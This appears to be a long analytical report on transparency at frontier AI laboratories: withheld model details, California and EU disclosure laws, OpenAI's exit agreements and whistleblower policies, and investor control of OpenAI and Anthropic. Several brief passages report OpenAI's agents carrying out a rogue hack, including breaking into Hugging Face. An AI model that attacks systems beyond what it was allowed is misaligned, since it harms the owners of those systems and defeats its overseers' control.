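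When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, anyone could pay to use the model, but the technical report left out its size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being and that safety would matter more later. Since OpenAI gave both reasons for the whole list, readers could not tell which details it withheld for safety and which for commercial advantage.

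In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but published a long system card describing its abilities. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected technology firms and maintainers of important software, so that they could repair their systems first. Of the three cases, this one has the strongest safety argument for withholding a model, because the danger was specific and defenders could use the delay. Anthropic alone decided who would get early access. It gave up some sales by limiting the release, though perhaps not many, since the model was expensive to run.

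The practice continued in November 2026, when OpenAI limited its own cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists said stricter vetting had made it harder for them to publish research papers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) cites a researcher as saying the company would not put out the transformer papers now. OpenAI could build ChatGPT on the transformer because Google had published the design in 2017.

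The sources are anonymous, but there are seven of them. A six-month embargo also makes more sense as a head start over rivals than as a precaution against misuse, because most dangerous methods would be just as dangerous half a year later.

### Who could use each fact

Companies often defend secrecy in general terms, so this table lists individual facts, with rough judgements of who could use each one.

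| Information | Use to an attacker | Use to a rival | Use to a regulator | Use to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high: a copy without safeguards | Very high | Low, if inspectors can test the model another way | Some: can run the model privately |
| Training methods | Usually low | Very high | Some, when a safety claim depends on them | Low |
| Data sources | Some: could plant harmful text | High | High: copyright and privacy | Some: legal risk and bias |
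| Training compute | Very low | Some | High: decides which laws apply | Low |
| Test results | Low for scores, high for some test material | Some | High | High |
| Incidents | High until the company fixes the flaw | Low | High | High |
| Energy and water use | Very low | Low, except for single training runs | High | Some |

Weights are the only item that would be extremely useful to both an attacker and a rival. Some companies release them anyway, and what those companies still withhold helps to test explanations for other kinds of secrecy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable downloadable models and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. Hiding the data does little to prevent misuse once anyone can download the model, so rivalry and the fear of copyright suits are likelier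 explanations.

Google told Wan and colleagues that it withholds its data sources for security, because somebody who knew them could "poison" the data, for example by planting text on a website the company copies. This could justify hiding the exact list of sites, but not hiding how much text the company used or in which languages. Anthropic gave one commercial reason for 27 of the 100 questions, which was to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

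Google argued that exact compute figures, combined with other facts, could reveal its methods to competitors and to "bad actors". The part about competitors is plausible, but a hacker or terrorist would gain very little from knowing how many operations a training run took. Regulators need the number because California and the European Union both use it to decide which models their rules cover. Outside estimates are a poor substitute, and Kaplan says those for Anthropic have typically been too high.

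Energy figures can also reveal the amount of compute to a rival who knows the type of chip. An H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If it runs at 40% of its maximum speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and nearly 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

But that applies only to a single training run. A yearly total for each data centre would cover many runs and all the customers' queries, so it would be almost no use to a rival but still useful to neighbours. Some local councils have nevertheless signed agreements to keep such figures secret. Google also objected that the industry has no standard way of reporting environmental effects. A company can answer this by explaining its method, as Meta partly did when it estimated the emissions from training Llama 4 at 1,999 tonnes.

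A company could safely publish a model's score on a biological weapons test, though publishing the prompts that got the model to help would be dangerous. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published test results for what their models could do, but only four published results for the risks when they released the model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had done the safety tests and that a report was forthcoming, but it had still not appeared a week later. OpenAI's card for Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, had also come weeks late. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Publishing a report late mainly lets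 the company avoid delaying a launch, and it doesn't keep anything from attackers, who can already use the model.

The software industry already has a reasonable custom for disclosing incidents. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the company time to fix it, often 90 days, before they publish. Under the same custom, OpenAI could have kept quiet about the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system for a few months. Instead it kept quiet for more than a year, until a newspaper found out.

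### What American law now requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the companies design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise, and then disclose the evidence for public bodies to check. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

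The law lets companies remove from what they publish trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than no disclosure, but trade secrets are a broad category, and the material Anthropic cut from METR's October assessment would probably qualify.

SB 53 makes companies keep the promises in their own frameworks, which also gives them a reason to promise little. In February 2026 the Midas Project, one of the groups behind *The OpenAI Files*, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the Midas Project said OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards that the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. If that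 defence works, other companies will presumably write ambiguous frameworks too. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI planned to spend on compute every ten minutes in 2026.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. But most of the definition applies only when someone has died or been hurt. The law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents in July (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The reports are confidential, and the state will not publish the first of its annual anonymised summaries until January 2027, so the public cannot yet tell how much the companies have reported.

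An earlier draft of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030. Winshell (2025) found in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Without audits, officials depend heavily on what the companies choose to measure.

Since January 2026, another Californian law, AB 2013, has required companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of the data used to train it, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. OpenAI and Anthropic posted general descriptions that would not help an author find out whether either company had used a particular book. xAI sued the state, arguing that the law forced it to give away trade secrets, and in March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own,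 so companies risk little by posting a vague summary.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a law on the same three subjects, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What Europe requires

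The European Union demands more information than California, but most of it goes to officials and business customers, not the public. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documents ready for regulators and publish a summary of their training data on an official form. For text copied from the web, the form asks large companies to list the top tenth of the websites they used, ranked by how much content they took. This list is much more specific than anything California's AB 2013 requires. A newspaper could often learn from it whether a company had copied its site, though probably not which articles.

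Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations normally have further duties, such as testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents. A voluntary code explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed part, and Meta did not sign. Wan and colleagues saw an early effect on companies' written policies when Google added harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the code, to its safety framework.

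The European Commission has been able to fine companies under these rules only since August 2026. It can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, a far more serious threat than California's $1 million. Four months is too short to judge whether it will use that power, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What companies have volunteered

Some of the most informative disclosures of 2026 went beyond what these laws require, including the loss charts that OpenAI and Anthropic published and METR's visit to Anthropic. A year earlier, both companies would probably have considered much of this too valuable to reveal. The exchange of charts also suggests that one company's disclosure can push its closest rival to do the same, at least when both want to influence the same debate about slowing down.

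Companies can stop volunteering such information whenever they like. A loss figure also depends on the text the company tests the model on, so outsiders without that text can't reproduce the result.

Companies can't choose the subjects on a standard questionnaire, but fewer are willing to answer one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies its researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did the following year. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy. The questionnaire covers data workers' pay, licensed books and water, none of which the loss charts or METR's visit covered.

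## Limits on what employees may say, and what comes out anyway

Employees may know the answers to questions their company leaves unanswered, but they are also the people it has the most power to silence.

### How a company can keep staff quiet

Technology companies routinely make staff sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal what the company hasn't made public. These agreements cover far more than trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, separates trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. Saunders wanted staff to be freer to talk about the second kind when it concerns a risk.

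A non-disparagement agreement, in which a person promises not to criticise the company, goes further than a confidentiality agreement. Someone who has signed one can't call a product launch reckless, even if newspapers have already reported every fact behind that opinion.

At a start-up, the pressure to sign usually comes from equity, which makes up much of employees' pay and vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. If the contract lets the company cancel vested equity, the company can threaten departing staff with the loss of pay they have already earned. A private company may also be able to apply pressure more quietly, by excluding people from tender offers, the occasional share sales it organises. Its shares don't trade on an exchange, so employees who are excluded can be left with valuable shares they can't sell.

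### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used all of these methods. In May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement that the company gave to departing staff. It banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it after signing, could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

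OpenAI gave at least two people only seven days to sign. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect their equity. Another former employee refused the first version and looked for a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation and warned instead that people who didn't sign could not take part in future share sales. It offered nothing in return except equity that staff had already earned. A contract normally requires each side to give something, so a court might have refused to enforce this one, but few people would risk losing a large sum to test that in court.

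OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

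Days later, Vox published leaked company documents, which Gizmodo took as a sign that Altman did know. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled employees' equity. Those papers let OpenAI cancel the equity of people who didn't sign a release within 60 days, reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero, and choose who could join share sales. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition.

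Chief executives do sign long legal papers without reading them, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he lied, but Kwon's is harder to explain. In 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, who now works for Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew.

On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing non-disparagement obligations, unless those obligations were mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this freed a majority of past employees. Outsiders couldn't check who was still bound, because anyone under a secret agreement couldn't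 say so. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had also promised to apply the same share sale limits to current and former staff.

OpenAI says it never carried out its threat, but it didn't have to, because most people signed. In July 2024 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its former employees had also signed non-disparagement agreements, and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

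### The complaint to the securities regulator

That month a second dispute became public, over whether OpenAI's agreements also stopped staff from talking to the government. A letter to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, asked the agency to act against the agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. SEC rules forbid companies, including private ones, to impede anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

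The insiders complained that OpenAI's terms appeared to make staff ask permission before going to a regulator. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked Altman for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and asked whether the company had agreed. Those records would be better evidence than either side's description of the agreements.

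### "A Right to Warn"

Current and former employees had already asked for much broader rights. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, June 2024) argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account as long as governments did not. Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

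The table compares their four requests with what OpenAI had done by January 2026, when it published a revised Raising Concerns Policy.

| What the signatories asked companies to promise | What OpenAI had done by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it | Dropped the standard ban and promised not to cancel vested equity |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Set up an anonymous line run by its compliance team, which decides whether to involve the board; staff may go straight to regulators; no independent organisation |
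| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Classed unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct, whether or not they involve trade secrets |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks when other routes have failed | No such promise, except where European law requires it |

OpenAI has done the most on the first request and the least on the last two. OpenAI (2026) defends its continued ban on revealing trade secrets on national security grounds. This is a reasonable argument for protecting model weights, but a poor one for stopping an employee from revealing that managers skipped a safety test.

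OpenAI (2026) promises to review safety concerns but does not promise a formal investigation. The compliance team may end its review if it concludes that the right people have already made the decision. For reports of misconduct, the company promises an acknowledgment within two working days and an update within 30.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's expanded policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy any frontier laboratory had published. It thought OpenAI had at least partly followed eight of its 13 recommendations. But it warned that a company's policy usually gives staff no rights they can enforce in court, and that employees who disagree with the outcome have no clear way to appeal.

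Other labs published less than OpenAI about their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic promised in October 2024 that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. It also told the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on safety, that it planned to publish more about its whistleblowing policy (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). The policy it published in December 2025 covered only breaches of its own safety framework. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that xAI said it had a policy that was not public, and that Z.ai preferred not to answer. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs by January 2026.

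### Dangers that break no law

American law protects many people who report crimes, but it rarely protects people who warn of a danger that breaks no law. The whistleblower laws Congress passed after the Enron fraud and the 2008 financial crisis mainly cover financial wrongdoing. A researcher who thinks an unreleased model is dangerous may have no violation to report, because few legal duties apply before release.

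The law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the danger breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues say private workers have no general federal equivalent, and that most states other than New York protect only reports of legal violations. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee if one had warned the government before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

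Where a law does apply, its protection can depend on whom an employee tells first. In *Digital Realty* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only to their employer. AIWI also cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases. That doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier, because if nine in ten whistleblowers tell their employer first, they would make up about nine-tenths of the cases even if both routes were equally dangerous.

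California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks if they warn their company, the state attorney general or federal authorities of such a risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to people who use it. AIWI found no promise of monthly updates in OpenAI's policy, though the company may send them anyway.

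Many serious concerns would fall below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if it was retaliation, SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped her, because harm to children from a chatbot would rarely qualify as a catastrophe under the law.

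Unusually, European law sometimes protects people who go to the press. According to OpenAI's summary, they can be protected if the authorities or the company have failed to act in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. The law also covers contractors, job applicants and former staff. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, now including the AI Act, so a European employee can more easily name the rule a company is breaking. But OpenAI applies these terms only in member states where it has at least 50 employees, and most of the people who build its models work in California.

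In the United States, Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies' employees and protect internal reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups behind it, but Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records no action since its introduction. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still only a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, called it the best chance of a vote. One of them, Koch, also leads AIWI.

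Congress could also change California's whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If the override covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees would depend on whatever Congress put in their place.

### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI has also put legal pressure on people who never worked for it. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, it sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven. One went to the Midas Project, co-publisher of *The OpenAI Files*, and another to Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a demand for his private messages with legislators,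 students and former OpenAI employees.

Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. The question was fair, because Musk is a direct competitor and had given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, another recipient. In April 2026 Kwon asked two state attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

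But OpenAI didn't need Encode's messages to legislators about an AI safety bill to find out who funded the group. Both Encode and the Midas Project said they had received no money from Musk. A subpoena can also hurt a small group that has nothing to hide, because the group has to pay lawyers to respond. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, told NBC that insurers had refused to cover the organisation because of the subpoena. Whatever OpenAI intended, other small groups now have a reason to hesitate before criticising it.

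Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. The company did not dismiss him, so staff could evidently criticise it in public by then, but a senior employee still thought a mild remark might be risky.

### Leaks as evidence

When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but this vague, second-hand claim turned out to be right. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, noted in a letter to Altman that Microsoft later acknowledged it had tested the model in India in 2022 before OpenAI's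 safety board approved it.

The exit-agreement leak also proved accurate, though not in every detail. Piper wrote that Kokotajlo had been forced to surrender his equity. Kokotajlo believed this, but OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, and within a week it promised that it never would. The contracts were much better evidence than people's expectations of how the company would use them.

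Leaks come from an unrepresentative group of people. Happy employees have little reason to call a journalist, and those with millions of dollars in unsold shares have a strong reason to stay quiet. Many of the people who do speak have left the company, often after losing an argument about safety, and some now work for a rival.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 20 of 100 departing employees have serious worries, and an agreement keeps 18 of them quiet. Outsiders hear from two people, as they would if only two had been worried and both had spoken freely. The lack of criticism from former OpenAI staff before May 2024 was therefore almost no evidence that they were content.

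Comparisons between companies need the same caution. Far more has leaked from OpenAI than from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and nobody from Meta or xAI signed the "Right to Warn" letter. OpenAI may have more to hide, but it has also had more public quarrels, more journalists investigating it and, since 2024, many former employees it has expressly released from their promises.

Employees can sometimes influence legislation without leaking anything. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a report that three senators were drafting a bipartisan AI safety bill in September 2026, largely because an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over fears that AI would get out of control. Under OpenAI's terms until 2024, a researcher who publicly gave that reason for resigning could have lost all the shares they had earned.

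## Whether investors changed how the laboratories are governed

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, which has directors but no owners, and the directors' legal duty was to its charitable purpose. Investors and staff now own roughly three-quarters of the business that grew out of it. But owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have gone to unusual lengths to separate the two. Investors without votes can still get their way by attaching conditions to their money or threatening to take it elsewhere.

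### OpenAI's capped-profit company

The for-profit arm that OpenAI created in March 2019 had investors but answered to the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors also agreed in writing that the company's duty to its Charter came before their returns.

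An early investor who put $10 million into OpenAI could receive at most 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for the case where OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. Otherwise the early investors gave up almost nothing, because very few investments return a hundredfold.

OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, but it did not publish them. According to The Economist, it also agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 207 times after four years and 619 times after ten, so an investor who had put in $10 million could eventually receive more than $6 billion. OpenAI had therefore begun to loosen the limit well before it abolished it.

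### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who held no shares in the company. Investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

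The board was legally entitled to dismiss Altman, but it lost control of events within days. Investors pressed for his return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman to run a new research group, and offered jobs to their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned.

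*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Only D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

Many employees were loyal to Altman, the board had barely explained itself, and the share sale would have made some of them rich. Nobody can now tell how much each of these reasons contributed to their decision to sign. It is clearer that Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, because staff could move together to a company with plenty of computing power and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the time that his company would have all the rights it needed if OpenAI disappeared.

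The directors could still have refused. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, which was a defensible reading of a nonprofit's duties. The board eventually settled, so the episode is good evidence that people with money and jobs to offer the staff could make it very damaging for a board to use its legal power. It does little to show that investors wanted less safety work. A law firm's review, cited by Stokel-Walker, blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over AI safety. OpenAI commissioned that review and published only a summary, but its conclusion fits Sutskever's later testimony that he had wanted Altman removed for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo about his conduct.

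### How the cap disappeared

Later investors wrote their demands into contracts. Those in an October 2024 funding round could reportedly reclaim their money if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese company SoftBank disclosed in 2025 that a planned $40 billion investment could shrink to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of that year.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The restructuring that took effect that October removed the cap on investors' returns, as investors wanted, but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with formal control.

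The Foundation holds 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director, according to Stokel-Walker. Microsoft held about 27% when the change took effect, and employees and other investors held the rest, though later share sales have probably diluted these stakes. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

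Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose that investors' caps add up to C and the company eventually pays out V to all its owners. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would receive V − C once investors had reached their caps. Under the new rules, it receives 0.26V. These are equal when V = C/0.74, or about 1.35C. If the caps came to $500 billion, the nonprofit would be better off with its 26% until the company had paid out about $676 billion, and worse off after that. At $5 trillion, it would get $1.3 trillion instead of $4.5 trillion. The Foundation also received a warrant for extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap.

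OpenAI's board also lost power over Microsoft. Microsoft's earlier licence did not cover AGI, and the board alone could decide when OpenAI had built it, so the board could have cut off the company's largest investor from its most powerful systems. Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel has to verify any declaration that OpenAI has built AGI, and Microsoft may use OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not they count as AGI. In April 2026 the two companies made the licence non-exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud company.

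OpenAI has kept the same legal form in 2026, but its oversight has changed slightly. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in if it disagrees.

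### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk argued in court that all this amounted to the theft of a charity. He accused Altman and Brockman of using the $38 million he had given OpenAI to build a business worth about $800 billion. His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the nonprofit in court to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach with its $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had made OpenAI remove its limits on profit.

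Much of the evidence concerned 2017, when the founders concluded that donations would not pay for the computing they needed. Emails show that all of them, including Musk, discussed a for-profit company, and that one of his employees registered one that September. They quarrelled about who would control it. Musk wanted most of the shares and to be chief executive, and Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. Musk replied that they should either leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed themselves. Altman and Brockman testified that he then tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company.

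Brockman's private journal was more damaging to OpenAI. In an entry from that autumn he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The entry is strong evidence that he saw the ethical problem, but weaker evidence that he planned to deceive Musk, because OpenAI did not set up its for-profit arm until March 2019, a year after Musk had left the board. The founders' papers are also evidence against the simple explanation that investors pushed OpenAI to become a for-profit. Its leaders wanted a for-profit company two years before Microsoft invested, although they wanted one because they expected to need investors.

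The jury never reached these questions. The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, and Musk sued in August 2024, so the claim was timely only if the breach occurred in August 2021 or later, or if he had no reason to know of it before then. OpenAI noted that it created the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and they rejected the claim against Microsoft for the same reason. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would accept it.

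The jurors stopped at the first question on the form, so they did not find, as OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said they had, that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts". Molo's belief that Musk would have won on the charity claim is also untested. He said he planned to appeal, but even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial before any ruling on whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. The attorneys general negotiated conditions and agreed not to object, but they didn't rule on that question either.

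### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, a few months before the crisis at OpenAI. The company explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose when their decisions would affect people far beyond the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect a growing number of directors.

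Outsiders could not tell how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of them could change it without the trust's consent. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the terms were still undisclosed on 22 October 2026, when the company was already courting stock market investors. Four days later Anthropic published the trust agreement, which critics had requested for years, with its S-1 filing to sell shares to the public.

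Anthropic now has five classes of shares. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which earn the same profits but have no votes. The other three classes carry votes but no claim on profits. The trust holds the only Class T share, and the Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders, holds the only Class F share. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares.

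| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Elect and remove four of the seven directors | The trust, though one seat needs extra approval |
| Elect the other three directors | Class F and Class A together, so in practice the founders |
| Decide other general shareholder votes | The founders, through Class F's fixed 50.1% |
| Vote on "certain limited matters" | Employees, through Class E |
| Appoint trustees | The existing trustees, by majority, after notifying a board committee |
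| Appoint or dismiss the chief executive | The board |
| Judge whether a model's risks are acceptable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and the trust must also approve |

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the trust's and founders' powers together as if they were percentages of one vote. The founders can win every general vote without being able to fill any of the trust's four seats. The trust can choose most of the board but has no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a risky project, the directors it chose would have to outvote the other directors.

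For part of 2026, the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust did not hold a majority on the company's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that one of them resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

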